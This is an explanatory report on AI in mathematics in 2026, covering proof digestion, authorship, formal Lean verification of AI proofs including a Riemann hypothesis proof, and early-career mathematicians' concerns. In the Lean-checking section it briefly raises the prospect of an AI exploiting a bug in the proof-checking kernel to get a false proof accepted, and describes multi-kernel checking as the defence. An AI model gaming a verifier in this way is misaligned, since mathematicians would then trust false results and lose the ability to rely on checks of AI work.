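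The modest forecasts describe ordinary practice. Searching the literature, talking through ideas and drafting a routine proof with AI require only a subscription, and large numbers of mathematicians were doing these things by the autumn. Only a few companies, sometimes with academic partners, work on thousands of problems at once. Gómez-Serrano's figure of two-thirds of his time falls somewhere in between, as he had worked with DeepMind for more than a year.

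Free software has narrowed the gap a little. Liu describes Rethlas, an open-source system in which one agent writes a proof and a second agent looks for errors without seeing the first agent's reasoning. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on the ordinary GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. A university group can run such a system on one hard problem for a few hours or days, which is much closer to Schmitt's conversation partner than to Tao's statistics.

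### Why digestion became the bottleneck

Two weeks after the April feature, Tao described a problem that mass production would cause. In a Mastodon thread summarized in Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, he divided research into finding a proof, checking it and digesting it. Digestion means working out which idea matters, simplifying the argument and connecting it to the rest of the field. He compared the three stages to gathering food, cleaning it and cooking it. People do not call a pile of raw ingredients a meal, and Tao predicted that mathematicians would stop counting "raw", "undigested" proofs as solutions.

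Suppose the specialists in a small field can find two proofs a month, check five and digest three. Finding proofs is the bottleneck. If AI speeds up finding and checking but not digesting, then digesting becomes the bottleneck once they find more than three proofs a month.

| Proofs per month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 2 | 50 |
| Could be checked | 5 | 40 |
| Could be digested | 3 | 3 |
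| Actually digested | 2 | 3 |
| Checked but left undigested | 0 | 37 |

Mathematicians find 25 times as many proofs as before but understand only 50% more, and the backlog of proofs they have yet to understand grows every month. In July, Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that a scarcity of proofs could give way to an overload.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that AI doesn't help with digestion, since models can explain an argument and suggest a shorter one. But software such as Lean can only confirm that a proof is correct, not that mathematicians have understood it. Somebody still has to read the proof, and the specialists best placed to do so were already scarce. Experts produced good explanations of the unit distance and Jacobian results within days, because each result concerned a single famous problem and many experts dropped other work to study it. The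 October release had 372 problems, and the digest that the number theorist Frank Calegari posted two days later covered only some of the results.

Some mathematicians think digestion was always the purpose of the work. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product", which he considers to be human understanding. But the profession has usually given prizes for proving famous conjectures, not for making the proofs readable. Harlev (2026), a Cornell PhD student, wants institutions to announce at once which activities they will value and then to hire and publish accordingly, as explained in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*. Liu thinks that people who understand and explain an AI-assisted proof add more to human understanding than those who obtained it, and that both add far more than those who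 built the tools.

### Cleaning up AI proofs

On 24 October Tao announced oai-math-revised, an online collection in which mathematicians can annotate and rewrite OpenAI's October manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, says its main targets are incomplete citations and unclear proofs. OpenAI promised better writing in future releases and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. The Simons Foundation has started a $15 million programme that will pay for community workshops on evaluating AI and give researchers access to AI tools. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money, so, as Torres points out, they are helping to pay for the standards their own tools need.

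AI can also find new proofs of old theorems. Pharos, another open-source system that Liu describes, took 20 hours to find a new algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved by other means. Without Pharos, GPT-6 Astra had failed to find one, even with an expert's guidance.

A student competition at the California Institute of Technology turned to the same kind of work after a bitter argument. In August, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student, suggested that a few friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try some open problems. The students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and got the full amount. OpenAI promised the same. They then announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would solve open conjectures and build new theories.

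Tasmin Chu, a graduate student, drafted an open letter asking for the event to be suspended. The thousands who signed feared that AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates, and that the event would produce a lot of slop. Terence Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, brought the two sides together. Mayla Ward, who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead.

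Kakaes reported in October that both AI companies had left the event, OpenAI by its own decision and Anthropic by agreement with the students. The trading firm XTX Markets and a nonprofit led by Tao stepped in. The organizers scheduled the new version for mid-November. Teams would work for 40 hours on a published list of problems, and some would then spend two months revising their results with mentors. One candidate was a proof of more than 250 pages that filled a whole issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* in 1963. The redesign shifted the students from work that AI had made easy to work that was now in short supply, and it won support from people who had wanted to stop the event altogether.

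### Who is the author of an AI proof?

OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the unit distance problem. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the blog had credited the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company deserved the credit. The October manuscripts name no people either. In a statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and genuine human work. The company said it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

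Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not allow AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Mathematicians traditionally also expect authors to understand their argument, to have checked it themselves and to answer for it, as described in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations by an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. When a model finds a proof alone, nobody may qualify as an author under these rules. The model cannot take responsibility, the person who typed the prompt may not understand the proof, and an expert who masters it later did not find it. A company's promise to correct errors does not replace an author who can give a seminar on the proof and answer questions.

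The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the summer. The declaration asks researchers to "affirm the humanity of authorship" and holds that credit and responsibility still belong to people. Timothy Gowers broadly supports the declaration but has not signed it. He objects to this passage in particular, according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*.

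Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving people credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, even if they did the rest by hand. This would reward choosing a problem or inventing a concept. But the tools improve every few months, so a young mathematician could lose credit for honest work while a journal was still considering it.

There is more agreement that authors should disclose how they used AI, though not on the details. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants all journals and conferences to require detailed statements. De Bie asks authors to name the model, the theorems it helped with and how it helped. Guo would normally describe only what the tools did, so that papers do not advertise a product, and some of the authors De Bie wrote to refused to name the model they used.

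Disclosure does not settle disputes over whose ideas a model used. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Fears like this give mathematicians a reason to hide what they are working on. Liu describes colleagues who keep their ideas to themselves until a paper is finished, in case other people or AI systems get there first. If many did so, that would hinder the large, open collaborations Tao hopes for.

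### Mathematicians who refuse

Only six of De Bie's 152 papers stated that their authors had used no AI, although some authors who didn't say whether they used it must have avoided it too. A few mathematicians refuse to use AI on principle. In August M. Weinreich published a case for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and in September others founded the Association for Human Mathematics to protect the subject as a human endeavour.

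A common argument on this side is that people do mathematics to develop their own intuition and understanding, and that these come only from slow thought. If so, a tool that supplies the answer removes the thinking that mattered. András Juhász of Oxford replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. His reply is strongest for results that many people want to use, and weaker for problems whose main value was the ideas people might have developed while trying to solve them, which was Tao's worry about Navier–Stokes.

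Mathematicians who decide not to use AI cannot stop others from using it on the problems they work on. The advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice about how to release results, but that it was important to keep testing its internal models on mathematics. On the night of the October release, Jake Boggan found a problem he loved on the list. In a comment that Willison reproduced, he wrote that he had spent "thousands of hours" on it and that the news that it was solved made him sad "in a far-off way".

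## Can computer checking make AI proofs reliable?

AI models can write proofs much faster than people can check them, which was already causing trouble by April 2026. Joel David Hamkins told Quanta Magazine that he was "despairing of this ocean of slop that is overwhelming our journal systems". Mathematicians use "slop" to mean large amounts of poor or wrong AI-written mathematics. Daniel Litt complained of "pollution of the commons by AI-generated nonsense", and Terence Tao thought that AI without validation was "too unreliable to be of use in any serious application".

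Many mathematicians hoped that formal proof would help. When somebody rewrites a proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author. The rewriting used to be slow work for specialists, but Tao said in April that "for the first time" it felt as if AI could formalize "a significant fraction of mathematics". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) also notes that each definition and lemma in Lean's shared library stays available to everyone, which makes later proofs easier to write.

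### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This one proves that 6 is an even number:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem six_is_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number *n* as even when *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. In the second line, "IsEven 6" is the statement, and everything after the last ":=" is the proof. The proof uses 3 as the value of *k*, and with "rfl", Lean confirms the equation by calculating both sides. With 2 in place of 3, the two sides would be 6 and 4, and Lean would reject the proof.

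Research proofs have far more steps, but the kernel, a small program, still checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, however somebody found the proof. This holds whether the author was a Fields medallist or a language model that is often wrong.

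Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof while they work. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean treat any goal as finished, even a false one. Anyone who checks a Lean proof therefore has to make sure it doesn't depend on a "sorry".

Most authors build on Mathlib, a library with more than 700 contributors. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

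### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Thomas Hales led one of the best-known manual formalizations, which covered his proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The project took about 20 work-years. In autoformalization, an AI model reads the paper and writes the formal proof itself.

The kernel catches any false step the model makes, but it can't catch a bad translation. Suppose a model shortened the definition above to *n* = *k*. Every number would then count as even, because *k* could be the number itself. Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even, since the logic would be valid under the altered definition. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao helped write, that a translation can compile and have a valid proof and still change the meaning of the original.

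Kevin Buzzard gives a subtler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A direct translation into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since no one could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then passes the check.

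Reading the statement can itself be a large job. In the autumn the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

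The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

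A Lean proof and a written proof of the same theorem can differ. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof could still contain errors.

### Four questions for the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest test of formal checking so far, because he released only the 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers counted 175,187 files containing 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge refused to post the written drafts, which he called a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He had said they ran to 250,000 pages, but admitted three days later that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,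 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

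The statement was the easiest part. Mathlib already had one, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 20 months earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The definition is a single line of code. In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exceptions are correct, since the function has no finite value at 1 and mathematicians have long known about its zeros at the negative even numbers.

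Compiling the code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day. But successful compilation means little by itself. In April 2025 a member of Lean's online forum offered a "formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis" that supposedly compiled in full without a "sorry", but the hypothesis remained open for another 19 months.

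The third check is necessary because a huge body of code could redefine a term unnoticed, so that a theorem with the right name proves something trivial. Volunteers wrote a short file that used only Mathlib and contained only the theorem's statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched this statement. One of them, Comparator, was only five months old, according to Lean's website. The proof could also have assumed its conclusion as an extra axiom, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

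Kernel bugs are a danger. Aaronson notes that past ones allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug. The defence is to check the proof with other kernels too, since kernels written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a bug. One of these, nanoda, accepted the entire proof in 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the check.

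A few slow runs had not finished when the communities announced their verdict, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), all six kernels had accepted the shorter proof by the next day. Hardly any reasonable doubt remains that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The generalized version covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, so it is narrower than its name suggests.

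### Masullo's 940 pages

Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft, which appeared on the same day, was checked very differently. Masullo had started 12 years earlier, while Alpöge's own timeline covers less than six weeks. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that the draft covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and he and Masullo both knew it still had gaps. Masullo had wanted another year to fix them.

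IANS (2026) presented the two announcements as a rare contest between AI and human reasoning, but it was hardly a fair one, since Alpöge had released a finished proof and Masullo an early draft. Comparing how the two were checked is more useful. No one could have certified 940 pages of ordinary mathematics in a day, but readers with AI models found problems in them within hours.

AI reading of this kind takes little effort because nobody has to translate anything into Lean. But it is much more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. A reported problem may be a misunderstanding, or easy to repair. If the models had found nothing, mathematicians still wouldn't have known that the proof was right.

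### How much mathematics has AI formalized?

Tao's April remark was about what AI might make possible, and most of the evidence since then supports him. Hales lists the main steps:

| Date | What AI formalized | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem | People had to help whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
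| March 2026 | The best sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | A large part of 26 textbooks | One project, by a group at Meta |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines in 11 days |

The Kepler project produced 500,000 lines, or about 25,000 per work-year, while Anthropic's model wrote about 1.2 million lines a day. This comparison overstates the model's advantage because AI-written code tends to be bloated, but the difference in speed is still enormous. Fermat's Last Theorem was also the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems set as formalization challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). In September Jared Duker Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code", and he talks of a trillion lines.

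In October seven experts on formalization objected to the rush. They included Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, whom Kakaes had quoted in April. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Mathematicians were already sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable mainly if people can reuse its parts, generalize them or learn from them. The seven experts doubt that Anthropic's 13 million lines will be much use for these purposes. Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof.

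Avigad and colleagues give the example of the startup Math Inc., which in February used AI to finish a formalization of sphere packing in eight dimensions that another team was already working on. The original team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues call a lousy formalization of known results "worse than no formalization at all". They fear that millions of dollars could go into libraries nobody wants, and that bad formalization could discourage people from doing it properly.

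Their alternative is a large, well-organized library that both people and AI models work from. A model could then check each step in Lean and drop faulty ideas at once. Much of that library does not exist yet. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, and one attempt in November to write just the statement took over 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides.

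AI can now formalize a significant fraction of mathematics, as Tao expected, at least well enough to confirm that the theorems are true. It has made much less progress towards building a library that mathematicians would want to use.

### Is a checked proof worth much if nobody understands it?

David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about the subject, thinks the whole approach rests on a mistaken idea of mathematics as a process for churning out theorems. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports his argument that people learn from a proof by following it, so a proof that only a computer can follow loses much or all of its benefit. He called autoformalization, at least as some companies practise it, "AI slop".

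The results of 20 November fit his argument quite well. Tao ranked three of them by how "digested" they were. The Euler equations result came with a readable paper, the Navier–Stokes result with a paper that was "technically human-readable" but needed more work, and the Riemann hypothesis result with only code. All three had Lean proofs. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from start to finish.

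François Charton of Axiom replied to Bessis that AI could also translate in the other direction, turning a Lean proof back into lemmas and a sketch in ordinary language. Charton works for a company that sells this kind of tool, but work on the Riemann proof soon gave him some support. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof, which had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. The guide is far from complete, because it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. Sernau's shorter proof is a bigger step. Alpöge had written of the original, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," and Sernau's compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A more readable edition has 300,000.

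Bessis also seems to underrate the value of knowing that a theorem is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the checked version became theorems immediately, before anyone understood the proof. Mathematicians looking for a simpler argument also know that they aren't trying to prove a false statement. His objection is much stronger for problems like Navier–Stokes, where the search was worth more than the answer.

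Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He says he believes Lean-checked results, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proofs himself. That is true, but mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't checked. With Lean, they have to trust a few small programs and the people who read the statement, which is usually safer than trusting an author and two or three referees.

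### Has it reduced the slop?

Formal checking has made AI's headline results much more secure. Aaronson pointed out on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October all lacked Lean code, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. About 55 percent of the release had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all have lacked it about 17 percent of the time. All three also failed because of a sign error, so they may be closer to one case than three.

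Researchers have started using Lean proofs to claim theorems. Computational Complexity (2026) described a Lean proof in September as a time-stamp, which lets people establish priority before they write a proper explanation. Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. This practice keeps wrong claims out of the news, but it also rewards people for publishing before anyone can read the argument.

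Nobody appears to have published figures since April on AI slop among journal submissions, so we cannot tell whether the problem Hamkins described has shrunk. Lean could deal with only part of it. Suppose a journal receives 100 AI-written papers, of which 60 have wrong proofs, 30 are correct but pointless and 10 are worth publishing. If the journal required Lean proofs, it could reject the 60 without sending them to a referee. Somebody would still have to check that each of the other 40 Lean statements matches its paper, and pick out the 10 papers worth publishing. The requirement might also encourage people to submit more papers that are correct but pointless.

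*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers. Buzzard, who published the piece on his blog, suspected he would not have believed it in 2024. Careful authors can now catch mistakes before submitting, but checking is still voluntary, and people who send journals unchecked AI output have little reason to do it unless editors insist.

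## Will mathematicians still be needed?

Kakaes reported that nobody he interviewed for Quanta Magazine's April feature thought AI would replace mathematicians or feared that the subject would become obsolete. This was the strongest point of agreement among their differing forecasts. Both claims are Kakaes's own summaries, and they differ because mathematics could survive as a subject while employing far fewer people. Several of the mathematicians he quoted were worried about jobs, training or the value of their skills.

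### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the world will still need mathematicians may mean any of these:

- Mathematics needs people to prove theorems.
- It needs people to choose the questions.
- It needs people to understand the results and explain them.
- Somebody will pay people to do these things.

One claim can be false while the others are true. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and laboratories employed people called computers, who did long calculations by hand. When machines took over the arithmetic, scientists still had to decide what to calculate and interpret the answers, but the job of human computer disappeared.

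| Claim | What people said about it in April |
|---|---|
| People to prove theorems | Tao thought the models of the time were nowhere near the hardest problems. Pak thought a few problems would need people for centuries. |
| People to choose the questions | Venkatesh said that human values govern how people formulate mathematics. |
| People to understand and explain | Venkatesh feared that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding. Tao and Hamkins feared that students would not learn. |
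| Paid jobs | Ono was concerned about the future of work. An unnamed mathematician feared that AI would stop the training of new researchers. |

Akshay Venkatesh told Kakaes that "there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of math". Pythagoras's theorem, for instance, can be a fact about the areas of three squares, a formula for the distance between two points, or the starting point for a definition of length in any number of dimensions. These closely related versions lead to different mathematics. Venkatesh wanted people to keep choosing among such formulations because he sees mathematics as partly an art. He did not say that AI would be unable to make those choices.

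Geordie Williamson told the big January conference that it was a mistake to react to AI with ignorance and fear, but he understood the fear. People have dedicated their lives to mathematics as a craft, he said, and its value "may be greatly diminished in the future". The craft could lose much of its value to mathematicians even if they keep their jobs.

### How views changed during 2026

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), an essay dated 3 March, Jeremy Avigad wrote that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can". He still expected mathematics to thrive, provided that mathematicians took charge of the new tools. So the consensus Kakaes reported in April did not depend on everyone believing that people would stay ahead of AI at proving theorems.

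Avigad was much less confident about jobs. He said universities employ mathematicians because some students enjoy the subject enough to major in it and many more need it for engineering, business or computer science. Fewer students may choose the major if doing mathematics comes to mean questioning an AI. Demand from the other students depends on other departments, and Avigad warned that engineering departments "won't need our courses" if mathematicians don't teach engineers to solve problems with AI.

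He developed this worry in August, in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026). The people he talked to seemed less afraid of losing their jobs than of losing the pleasure of thinking, since it is hard to keep struggling with a question that ChatGPT can answer in seconds. Avigad's main worry was that scientists, engineers and businesses that now look to mathematicians for guidance might turn to AI instead, and that mathematics would then lose much of its legitimacy. He wanted mathematicians to respond by inventing new uses of AI rather than just consuming what companies sell.

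Avigad also pointed out that mathematicians have feared for their subject before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was so disgusted by the trend towards abstraction that he expected mathematics to perish before the end of the century. Siegel was wrong, but the comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians themselves introduced the abstract methods, and the new style needed at least as many of them as the old one.

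Ken Ono's public statements became much gloomier. In April he had a "rosy picture" of AI's benefits for research, though he was also concerned about work and training. On 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Jordana Cepelewicz, Quanta Magazine's mathematics editor, described the talk in *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Ono told the students that they "need to brace" and that they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist," or into one very different from what they expected.

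The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid such a bleak future, a student with trembling hands asked what his "very best" was. theHigherGeometer wanted to know how Ono replied, but his answer isn't in the article. Ono works for Axiom, which builds the kind of tool the students feared, and this may explain some of the anger, though it doesn't make his warning wrong.

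Five days after Ono's talk, Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. He expected that any theorem he proved from then on would be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to prove it. He has no idea what to tell his graduate students when they ask about careers.

"Dethroned" was probably too strong a word for the situation in September. In October, OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the open problems it tried, and mathematicians guided the AI in several of the year's greatest proofs. But nobody else had solved the problems the model failed on, so its failures show that work remained but not that people would do it better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made Aaronson's forecast look stronger.

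Younger writers have gone further. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a PhD student who wrote in July that he was suffering "a profound spiritual crisis". Like Williamson, Hampshire fears that mathematics will become a quaint craft. Logan Graves, who works on the philosophy of mathematics, thinks that the era of human mathematicians is ending and that the community's role will resemble that of priests, and later monks. Graves has dropped the first claim and kept a version of the third, in which people preserve and contemplate mathematics without advancing it.

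Williamson returned to the subject in the autumn, when he finished the notes to his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. When he began preparing the lecture in early May, he thought he would have to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research. By the time he wrote the notes, several colleagues were telling him that the AI companies would soon lose interest in mathematics and that things would settle down. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) calls this "wishful thinking" and expects the models to keep improving. But he strongly believes that human mathematics will "survive and flourish".

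Daniel Litt used the same words in an August essay, although he was "broadly optimistic" rather than certain. Kasirzadeh also quotes Terence Tao's forecast that the community "will emerge stronger and more resilient than before". None of them promised that the number of paid mathematicians would stay the same. Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to overtake mathematicians within two years. He told a press conference in July that he didn't think the profession would "exist the way it exists right now", Understanding AI reports. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal that month, said he was more optimistic.

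### What the Leiden Declaration tries to protect

Mathematicians had begun to organize a response before the summer's results. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 people, including Johannes Schmitt from the April feature, spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They published it on 2 June 2026, and by late November it had 4,445 signatures. The International Mathematical Union, Avigad's institute and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society have endorsed it. Ulrike Tillmann, the union's vice president, wrote in its endorsement that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour".

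Tillmann's "should" matters because the declaration is a statement of values, not a forecast. It says that mathematics develops people's understanding and judgment as well as producing results, and that automation could permanently destroy some of this. It adds that the threats often fall most heavily on students and early-career mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao calls the declaration's 23 recommendations "an excellent starting point".

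The declaration also raises concerns about who chooses the questions. As technology companies become more involved, researchers may pick problems because AI handles them well, even when experts consider other problems deeper. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* explains that companies may prefer problems that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. People would then still choose the questions, but many of them would work for AI companies. To prevent this, the declaration proposes public money for computing and for research laboratories that don't depend on industry.

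The authors acknowledge that companies offer good pay and interesting work at a time of "underfunding of higher education and precarious academic employment", but they don't ask universities to protect posts for young mathematicians. Most of their recommendations concern disclosure, attribution, publishing and regulation, which would improve existing jobs in mathematics without creating new ones.

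profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks the values are well stated but that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics. The two can come apart. Publishing in peer-reviewed journals is part of the culture, for example, and understanding is a value that people might serve in other ways. Mathematicians also disagree about what they want to preserve. "There's not consensus," Tsimerman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August.

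### What early-career mathematicians said

Most of the people in this debate have permanent jobs, but Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 people who do not. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October. It opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI's October release.

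The questions covered careers, use of AI, motivation and the long-term health of the field. One asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task was digesting proofs. Another asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Brandenberger and colleagues were most struck that 69.9 percent of the 266 who answered, or about 186 people, had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

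This figure shows how many people had become less likely to stay, but not how much less likely, so someone whose chances of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who had decided to leave. The question also didn't mention AI. People answering a survey about AI were probably thinking of it, but some may have had other reasons, such as tight research budgets.

The larger problem is that people chose whether to take part. If the 266 respondents were a random sample, the true figure would probably be within about six points of 69.9 percent. But if people whose chances of staying had fallen were twice as likely as everyone else to fill in the survey, the true share would be about 54 percent, or about 44 percent if they were three times as likely. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check.

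The survey is better evidence of why young mathematicians are worried. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written comments, rather than the most dramatic ones. Several people were afraid that AI would solve their problem before they could. One described a visiting student who heard about a lab's unfinished work and privately sent the lab's head an AI-generated proof of one of its problems. Others had stopped discussing their research openly or avoided well-known conjectures, because months of work could become worthless overnight.

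Hiring was another common worry. One person pointed out that senior mathematicians had proved their ability before AI could write papers, and that "nobody's going to fire a professor of 30 years with tenure". Hiring committees have no such record for new PhDs. Some people felt pressure to use AI just to keep up with colleagues who published more. The cost of AI subscriptions adds to the pressure, since 62 percent of the 181 people who answered a question about them paid out of their own pockets.

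Some mathematicians were using AI to learn faster or attempt harder problems, and one was relieved that it might end the culture of "publish or perish". A few thought it was parochial to worry about mathematics when AI might threaten everyone's survival. One person was getting more done than ever but had become "much more pessimistic about the future", expecting AI to take over the remaining tasks within a year or two.

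### Homework and the training of researchers

Joel David Hamkins told Quanta Magazine in April that AI was already writing a substantial fraction of the homework his students handed in. He used to assign a lot of homework and thought it very valuable, but he didn't want to be "the AI cop", so his students now do quizzes and other work in class. Tao worried that students would not build up their "mental muscles" if AI could instantly solve their assigned problems.

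Moving the work into the classroom stops the cheating, but it leaves less room for problems that take several evenings. Avigad objected in March that in-class exams deprive students of tools they will have throughout their careers, which makes little sense for a future engineer. The two concerns partly apply to different students, because an engineer may only need a reliable answer, while a future researcher needs the ability that comes from finding answers without help. But mathematics departments usually teach both groups, often in the same first-year courses.

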